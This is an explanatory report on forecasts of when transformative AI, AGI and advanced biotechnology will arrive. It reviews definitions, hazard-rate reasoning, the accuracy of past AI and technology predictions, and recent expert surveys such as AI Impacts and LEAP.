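# The arguments for and against long timelines to transformative AI and advanced biotechnology

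## What are transformative AI and advanced biotechnology, and how long is a long timeline?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress or taking over most human work. Advanced biotechnology here means biotechnology that can change human beings, above all by greatly increasing their intelligence or lifespan. Forecasts of when either will arrive range from a year or two to several centuries. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about science and economics, but much of it comes from people using one word for different events or quoting a single year from a very wide range.

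### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the best known of the milestones and the worst defined. It roughly means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review drafted largely by language models and checked by its human authors, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", without specifying which tasks count or how many make "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead score AI systems on ten domains of human cognition taken from psychometrics. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a clear weakness. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but fall well short of the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's, which requires AI to be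 "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from the valley and plan for it, but once they are in the haze, they can't say exactly when they entered it. He thinks AI development has already entered the haze. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best current systems already count as AGI, and Ord, who sets a slightly higher bar, calls the claim debatable. Because of this ambiguity, a forecast of "AGI" that doesn't define the term is now almost impossible to check.

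Katja Grace and colleagues use two further milestones in the surveys of AI researchers they run for the research group AI Impacts. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply" than people can. Full automation of labour means that machines could take over every occupation entirely. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but respondents' median forecasts in 2023 were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues asked what machines could feasibly do and told respondents to ignore adoption, so the gap can't be explained by economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a requirement for full automation. Much of the gap is probably an effect of wording, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on any one survey date.

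A narrower milestone is the automation of remote work. In 2023 the forecasters Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This milestone excludes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so reaching it does not require good robots. Counting only current jobs keeps the target from moving as new ones appear.

Transformative AI differs from all of these because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions in 2016. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he made the idea more concrete with what he called PASTA, meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Economists often translate the idea into "explosive growth", or world economic growth of more than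 30% a year. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

Ord offers several markers of his own. AI might double the global rate of technological progress, make half of all people permanently unemployable, or be able to take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing aims its makers did not intend). These markers could be met at different times, since the last is a capability that AI could have for some time before unemployment changed at all.

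The two biological milestones are large cognitive enhancement and radical life extension, and neither has an agreed threshold. Large cognitive enhancement means raising people's ability to learn and reason far beyond what schooling achieves, whether by selecting or editing embryos, by drugs or by brain implants. Lifting the average person to the level that about one in a thousand reaches today, a gain of some 45 IQ points, would clearly qualify. Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so that people commonly live in good health past about 120, roughly the longest anyone is known to have lived. Curing every cancer would fall far short of this, adding only a few years to average life expectancy, because people would still die of the other diseases of old age.

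### Three dates that debates confuse

A timeline for any of these technologies can end when somebody first builds it, when it becomes affordable and reliable enough for ordinary use, or when it has changed the world. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment and the onset of societal transformation. The milestones refer to different stages. Most definitions of AGI concern what someone has built. The definition of HLMI includes the words "more cheaply", so it also covers affordability. Most definitions of transformative AI concern a changed world.

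A computer scientist and an economist could both expect a laboratory to build AGI in 2030, yet differ by 17 to 37 years on when AI will transform the economy. The economist might expect this between 2050 and 2070, because productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The computer scientist might expect it by 2033, because software spreads over the internet, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough AI could help to install itself. If a newspaper reported one forecast as "AI in four years" and the other as "AI in forty", readers would think the two disagreed about computer science, when they actually disagree about how quickly the economy will adopt AI.

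In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests one mechanism behind such a lag. A newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate who has more raw ability than anyone else at the firm but doesn't know its culture, has no relationships there and hasn't earned anyone's trust. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they still couldn't gain experience of events that haven't happened yet, such as the next recession. Ord guesses that such a system would take between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

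In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time from AGI to an AI that, given factories and laboratories, could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under two years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty. If AGI arrives in 2030, his estimates imply a 25% chance that the more powerful AI arrives in 2080 or later. A forecaster can therefore expect one milestone soon and still see a substantial chance that the other is many decades away.

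In biology, the dates can be further apart for reasons unrelated to engineering. A child born from an edited embryo needs about two decades to become an adult scientist, and people may choose not to use a technique at all. Ord told Wiblin that the intellectuals of 1900 would be bewildered to learn that humanity could now clone people and alter their descendants, but that almost nobody wanted to. His argument is stronger for cloning, which biologists have achieved in monkeys, than for increasing intelligence, because nobody yet has a reliable way to increase it by a large amount.

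### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. A single year quoted from it may be the mode, which is the most likely year, the median, which is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, or one end of an interval. An 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines. In the forecast that Forethought reproduces, his mode for AI at the level of top human experts is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Such forecasts typically have a long right tail because a future event cannot arrive earlier than today, but there is no limit on how late it can be. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three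 years to a hundred years away. He remarks that most listeners treat a named year as the point after which they can complain that the event has not happened.

Another way to express a timeline is the hazard rate, the probability that a milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of still waiting after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The median is the *n* at which that chance falls to one half:

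*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *h*)

The result is 16 years with *h* = 4.2% and 198 years with *h* = 0.35%. These are yearly chances of about one in 24 and one in 286, and nobody could tell them apart by watching a few uneventful years.

| Yearly hazard | 10% chance of arrival within | Median | 90% chance of arrival within | Chance of taking over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 2.5 years | 16 years | 54 years | 0.02% |
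| 0.35% | 30 years | 198 years | 657 years | 50% |
| Even odds between the two | 5 years | 45 years | 459 years | 25% |

The bottom row describes someone who gives each hazard a 50% chance of being right. Her 80% interval stretches from five years to more than four centuries, although neither view alone is so vague in its early years. Her hazard falls from about 2.3% a year at the start to 0.9% after 45 years without success, because by then she should be about 85% confident in the slow view.

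Karnofsky makes the same point about the actual record. Thousands of years of failed attempts at AI would be strong evidence that the problem is very hard, but the field dates only from 1956, and a few decades of failure do little to rule out that it is fairly easy. A constant yearly chance of success is also only a convenient baseline, since the real chance can rise as each year's work brings the goal closer.

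### How twenty years came to count as long

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) describes how the meanings of "short" and "long" have changed. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with "short" timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within perhaps 10 or 20 years, while those with "long" timelines saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 or so. Toner recalls a 2016 post that used 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. In 2021, Karnofsky still felt obliged to write an essay on the burden of proof before defending that same figure, along with a roughly 50% chance by 2060.

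In 2026, Ord cited Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045, as a good example of someone with long timelines. A decade earlier, the same date would have placed him among those who expected advanced AI soon. Toner concludes that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s should be jarring, although it is now treated as a cautious forecast.

One reader who replied to Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that timelines had shortened only within tech circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs, and they laughed and said not in their lifetimes. This is only one anecdote, and the physicists may not have followed the field, but the reader was right that what counts as "long" depends on whom one asks. It can also change within months. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with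 AGI timelines in 2026?* that many experts had lengthened their timelines over the previous year, then shifted back toward shorter ones while he was still preparing a video to explain why.

This report therefore calls a timeline long if its median is at least 20 years away, which from 2026 means 2046 or later. Erdil's 2045 is a year too early to count. "Decades" means a wait of 20 to 100 years, up to 2126. "A century" means 100 to 200 years, and "several centuries" means 200 years or more, so 2226 at the earliest.

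The case for long timelines rests on four premises:

1. **Hard problems.** Today's AI lacks abilities that more computing power and data will not supply, and finding them will take decades of research.
2. **No rescue by automation.** AI that does AI research will not remove those obstacles quickly, because experiments, computing power or new ideas will still be scarce.
3. **Slow diffusion.** Once capable AI exists, firms and governments will take decades to reorganise around it.
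4. **Slower biology.** Living things take time to grow, to respond to treatment and to age, so enhancement and life extension will lag even if AI does not.

Someone can deny the claim without rejecting all four premises. She can grant that the problems are hard and still expect AGI soon if she thinks machines will do the research. Diffusion can be slow even if a laboratory builds AGI next year, so the economy may take a long time to change after the technology arrives. The premise about biology can also hold if AGI arrives soon, though it is weaker if AI can find substitutes for slow experiments on living bodies.

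A timeline of several centuries is a much stronger claim than one of several decades, and the usual historical comparison, with electric power, does not support it. If AGI arrived in 2030 and then took 40 years to transform the economy, the longest lag seen with electric power, the transformation would come in 2070. That is 156 years too early to count as a timeline of several centuries.

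## How accurate were past forecasts of AI and other technologies?

The oldest argument for a long timeline is that leading researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected advanced AI within a few decades and were wrong, so we should discount similar predictions today. Most versions of the argument rest on four or five quotations. Nearly all of them are genuine, but they poorly represent what the field as a whole believed. They are also a small part of the record of technology forecasts, which contains errors in both directions.

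### The promises of the 1950s and 1960s

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the published version of a talk Simon gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

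Ten years later, the strongest chess programs still played well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction instead of ten. The theorem took almost as long. *The Mechanization of Mathematics* treats that prediction as fulfilled on 10 December 1996, when the *New York Times* reported a computer's proof on its front page. Music was easier, partly because Simon had set a lower bar for it. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint when he spoke. Psychologists mostly continued to write their theories in words rather than as computer programs.

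Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Popular accounts date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many of the original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. The forecast was wrong on either date. The commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists to one narrow task. One of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986 by helping to configure customers' orders, but it could do nothing else. In the surrounding text, Simon qualified his forecast, saying he expected people to keep their advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face.

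The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast for advanced machine intelligence several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that anyone built one within a century. He thought that more likely than not, but few people who quote him mention the condition. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he wrote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (published in 1966), that a machine far surpassing every human intellectual activity would probably exist before 2000. In 1970 he estimated 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had moved from about 1979 to 1994 in 11 years, and the century ended without such a machine.

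Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, his deadline was 1997. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion that year, but it could only play chess.

Minsky probably did not make the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in "three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot as nearly ready to explore the moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

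### What the rest of the field expected

In 1973, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results of a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's paper gives few details about the method, and it isn't clear that he ran the survey himself.

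The median answer was therefore about 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that this was longer than respondents gave in almost any later survey up to 2015. Respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. The poll is still strong evidence compared with the famous quotations, because it had 63 usable responses, while the main database of published AI predictions held only 11 others from before 1980.

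The largest group in the 1972 poll, which answered "more than 50 years", was right, since human-level AI had not arrived by 2022 on any ordinary definition. If the best systems of 2026 already qualify as AGI, the group that answered "50 years" was off by only a few years. The poll can't show that researchers were equally cautious in 1957, because by 1972 they had seen 15 years of disappointing results.

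The expert systems boom of the 1980s doesn't fit the story of constant promises of human-level AI very well either. Muehlhauser thinks its enthusiasts were mostly excited about profitable narrow programs. People who collected AI predictions found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for something like human-level AI, and all three were extrapolated from computing power. AI researchers themselves introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior figures warned younger colleagues against overclaiming.

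### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tried to assess AI forecasts by counting them rather than relying on anecdotes. The Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year with even odds when someone gave a probability, and the median expert's date when a source reported several. When a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger form of AI, Armstrong used that date unadjusted.

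The forecasts varied widely, with experts often 50 years apart. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for the idea that people always predict AI is about 20 years away. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. The expert and non-expert forecasts were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala suspected both groups of guessing in the same way.

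That comparison was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread column in the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column recorded how each prediction was made, and one of its eight possible entries, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts. An AI researcher who used a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Good and two others appeared on both sides of the comparison.

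Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation, and the groups no longer looked the same:

| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Each group is small, and an obvious explanation for the pattern, unrelated to skill, is that people who believe AGI is near are more likely to work on it. Muehlhauser adds that the collection is narrow. Of the 65 forecasts by individuals that he examined, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, one circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

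After the correction, forecasts still clustered at around 20 years in every group except "everyone else". In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) suggests a reason. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter forecast seems rash without a clear path to the technology, and a longer one seems overconfident without a specific obstacle in mind. By his rough reading of the collected forecasts, the median date had moved later by about a year every year. A forecast of 20 or even 50 years can therefore reflect ignorance about when the technology will arrive.

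### Technology forecasts in general

Forecasts of human-level AI can't settle how well experts predict when new technologies will arrive, because human-level AI, by most definitions, doesn't exist yet. Several researchers have instead checked forecasts whose outcomes are known.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright, in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), had a panel review the list, and it judged that fewer than half of the innovations had appeared on time. That is a poor result for forecasts described as very likely. In computing and communications, however, about 80% had appeared on time.

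*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. Quantitative methods such as extrapolating a trend were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. A companion analysis by Carie Mullins in 2012, which Muehlhauser calls the most exhaustive he has seen, also favoured quantitative trends over expert judgement.

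In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts from the 1990s of the military technology of 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, and much higher for information technology than for equipment meant to have physical effects. Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov scored best and Heinlein worst.

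Taken at face value, these results count against the view that technology always arrives later than forecast, and suggest that people forecast computing better than other fields. But there are good reasons not to rely on them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, commissioned a new one from Mullins, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

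Vague wording makes some past forecasts hard to judge. In 1972, a forecaster predicted that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be checked against the measured figure of about 370. In 1964, another predicted that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and judges could disagree about whether a chess computer counts. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics.

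Past forecasters' scores are also hard to interpret. Forecasters rarely stated a probability, so a record of 50% correct doesn't show whether they were cautious or overconfident. Someone can score well by predicting easy things, and the studies seldom included a simple method for comparison, such as extending last year's trend, to show how easy the questions were. Few of the original forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts. The studies also could not isolate what made one method better than another, because forecasters chose their own methods and questions. Muehlhauser also doubted that old forecasting exercises resemble the kind he needed for making grants, and forecasting AGI probably resembles them even less. Fye and colleagues' finding that errors ran equally in both directions is the best evidence available, but it may not hold in every case.

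### Driverless cars

Forecasts about self-driving cars are a useful test of accuracy because they were recent, came from people building the technology, and mostly had target dates that have now passed. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was committed to making sure that his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence when he turned 16 in four and a half years. In 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

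In October 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the general public in part of Phoenix. By Brin's standard, the technology took eight years to arrive instead of five, but it fell far short of Urmson's. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an unsigned website that collects failed forecasts, lists Urmson's remark as false because no service in 2020 let a teenager do without a licence. That judgment is fair, although Urmson was describing a goal as much as making a forecast. Musk's million cars did not appear either. Tesla started its first small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car.

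Waymo then grew quickly. In 2025 it gave about 14 million rides, more than three times as many as in 2024, and by the autumn it had roughly 2,500 cars. But it was still a tiny part of road transport. Even if every ride had been ten miles long, Waymo's cars would have covered about one mile for every 23,000 that Americans drove that year.

The forecasts were a few years out on when someone would build a working driverless car and much further out on when such cars would change daily life. The delay came largely from rare events. Engineers had cars that could manage most ordinary trips long before they could do without a driver, because a car that copes with 999 trips in 1,000 still needs someone ready to take the wheel. AI that writes reports or code may escape some of this delay, since a person can check its work before anything happens, but AI that runs a power station or treats patients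 will not. In either case, the example supports scepticism about forecast dates for widespread use more than about those for a first working system.

### Forecasts that were too late

Expert pessimism has an equally poor record. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by a report of the speech, thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day or so. A reactor was running in Chicago nine years later. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

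Solar power is a better example because the official projections were wrong. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades as factories made more of them, but the agency's modellers kept expecting solar power's growth to level off.

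The progress that language models made in 2022 and 2023 also surprised most experts, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. In 1963, the information theorist Claude Shannon warned that technological prophecies are usually "far too conservative" because people extend a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

Like Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, Rutherford's and Wright's are famous because they were wrong, so they can't show how often experts are too pessimistic. But they do show that leading practitioners can err in this direction. Wright understood his problem as well as anyone alive, and he overestimated the time needed by a factor of 25.

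### If earlier forecasts failed, will this one?

The failed forecasts that people cite are a biased sample. Most early AI papers gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Later writers then picked out the boldest statements. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions has categories for false and open forecasts but none for forecasts that came true, and it still attributes the *Life* quotation to Minsky. A collection of successes would also be biased. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls thinking that several acquaintances were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. He now says the bet was spectacularly successful, but he remembers those people because they turned out to matter.

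A second problem would remain even if every quotation were accurate and the collection complete. Until advanced AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, however skilled the forecaster. If somebody in 1967 correctly predicted AGI for 2035, we can't yet count her forecast as a success. Similarly, just before the Wrights' first flight, every forecast of powered flight whose date had passed was wrong. The 15 expired forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala plotted were bound to be wrong, so we can infer little from their failure about the 80 whose dates lay ahead.

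A better version of the argument depends on why the early forecasts failed and whether the cause is still there. Many early AI researchers believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess would capture the essence of thought. They also wrote their programs as explicit rules and searches, which worked on small problems but failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised these methods in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser had expected to find the report weak, but judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. In 1961, Shannon had suggested that recognising patterns or translating languages might take a different sort of computer, in which no single component had a simple job that anyone could describe, which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI.

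The critics were right about a method that the field has since largely abandoned, which weakens the analogy. It still has some force, because people could make the same mistake with neural networks that a 1982 article in *Fortune* called the "first-step fallacy", which means taking early success on easy problems as a sign that the same approach will eventually produce a machine with useful general intelligence. Whether today's methods lack something essential has to be judged by studying those methods, not from Simon's errors.

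It also matters whether a forecast is a guess or an extrapolation of a measured trend. Good called his 1978 date a guess, and nobody could have checked it against evidence in 1970, whereas anyone can compare a trend with new data each year. But extending a trend only forecasts the quantity being measured. In 1988 Moravec extrapolated computing power to predict "humanlike abilities" by about 2010, which also required assuming that enough computing power would produce those abilities. The computing power arrived roughly on schedule, but the abilities didn't. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much older case. The historian Henry Adams began with the rate at which coal extraction doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

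One rough way to use all the past forecasts is to divide the time each development took by the time forecast for it. A ratio above one means the forecast was too early.

| Forecast | Forecast wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Important theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 10 | 39 | 3.9 |
| Machines able to do any human work (Simon, 1960) | 20 | 66 so far | at least 3.3 |
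| Ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1962) | 16 | 64 so far | at least 4 |
| Driverless cars for ordinary people (Brin, 2012) | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 244 gigawatts of solar power (International Energy Agency, 2009) | 21 | 7 | 0.33 |
| Human flight (Wilbur Wright, 1901) | 50 | 2 | 0.04 |

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AGI in ten years. Someone who looks only at the AI rows in the table might multiply the ten years by four and answer 2066, a long timeline. Someone who thinks errors run both ways would multiply and divide by four, which gives a range from 2029 to 2066 and leaves the central date at 2036. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's future are largely disputes about how to read the history of technology, and the choice between these two corrections is an example. The AI rows are more relevant to AGI, but they are few, and they are in the table because they are famous mistakes.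 Fye and colleagues had a much broader sample, though it contained nothing quite like AGI. A reasonable compromise is to make the central date somewhat later and widen the range a good deal more.

Neither correction produces a timeline anywhere near several centuries. A ten-year forecast would have to be too short by a factor of 20 for the actual wait to be 200 years. Good's forecast will have been that far off only if his ultraintelligent machine doesn't arrive before 2282. The record doesn't rule this out, since nobody yet knows the final ratio in his row, but it gives no particular reason to expect it.

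Some of the people who knew this history best responded with very wide ranges. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that success would take conceptual breakthroughs and anywhere from "five to 500 years". His forecast has held up better than Simon's, mainly because it excluded so little. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave a 70% chance that human-level AI was between 10 and 120 years away, or between 2026 and 2136.

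## What do forecasters expect now, and how have their recent forecasts fared?

Nobody can yet grade today's forecasts of AGI, but today's forecasters are easier to check than Simon and Minsky were. Many state probabilities and answer the same question again every year or two. They also predict smaller things, such as next year's test scores, and most of their recent predictions of this kind underestimated progress. It is less clear whether these misses should bring the expected date of AGI forward.

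### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows the year by which each milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, according to the combined answers. The dates from the 2024 survey come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, and those from the first survey come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

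| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in the first six years. It then moved 12 years earlier in the survey that followed ChatGPT's release, and another five years earlier in the next. Across all the surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. All these dates assume that no major disruption holds science back, as AI Impacts made clear in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, so a war or a long legal ban would push them later.

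About 10% of the 19,874 people invited to take the 2024 survey responded. A rate that low could bias the results, but Korzekwa and his co-authors checked the 2023 survey for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. A more serious problem is that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. If people at these companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as the companies' public statements suggest, a forecast that represented the whole field would be somewhat earlier than 2042.

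The latest date is also less new than it looks in the table. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an older poll in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Its test was easier, covering most human professions rather than every task. Still, someone who saw only that poll and the latest one would conclude that expert opinion had barely changed in over a decade.

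A more recent poll is weak evidence because it was small. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much lower standard than HLMI. 52% also said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough very soon.

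### Why two similar questions give dates 56 years apart

By its definition, full automation of labour should be feasible no later than HLMI. Yet the 2024 survey's forecast for it was 56 years later than the one for HLMI, and the survey paper states that the reason for such a large gap is unknown. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual gave inconsistent answers. But the two groups were similar, so the wording must account for most of the difference. Perhaps people asked about "every task" think of tests that AI keeps passing, while those asked about "every occupation" think of jobs such as surgeon and priest.

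The gap is the largest of several such effects. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) re-examined the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Half the respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years away. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by given dates, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. Reversing the question moved the date by 20 years, about as much as the published date moved between 2016 and 2024.

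The results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. AI Impacts instead fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the probabilities for each year. By this method, full automation reaches an 80% chance only in 2843. The date is so late because of a minority of sceptics. If a fifth of respondents think full automation has almost no chance of ever happening, the average can never get much above 80%, however sure the others are.

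Adamczewski prefers to pool the two questions and use the median respondent's probability for each year. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is fairly confident that pooling the questions is an improvement, but has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. He also found that the press had reported the HLMI date far more widely than the later one. Quoting only 2042 from the latest survey likewise leaves out the later answer to nearly the same question.

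These problems cast much more doubt on the dates themselves than on the trend towards earlier ones. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical, so the recent shift probably reflects a real change of opinion. But we can't tell from the survey whether researchers have long timelines, because the 2042 date falls just short of the 20-year threshold and the 2098 date is far beyond it.

The full-automation question also produced nearly all the multi-century forecasts. Among the 2023 respondents who gave dates for it, at least 15% thought a 50% chance was 200 or more years away. For HLMI, the answer at the same percentile was only 50 years. Even for full automation, the median forecast for reaching a 90% chance fell from 200 years in the 2016 survey to 100 years in 2023.

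### The LEAP panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about AGI, which it defined as AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on geopolitical questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median panelist gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

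Because the 2050 date is conditional, it is earlier than the experts' unconditional median. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Those figures fit a nearly constant hazard rate of a little over 2% a year, which would bring the chance to 50% in about 2058, eight years after the headline date. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it suggests that the typical LEAP expert expects long timelines by any current standard.

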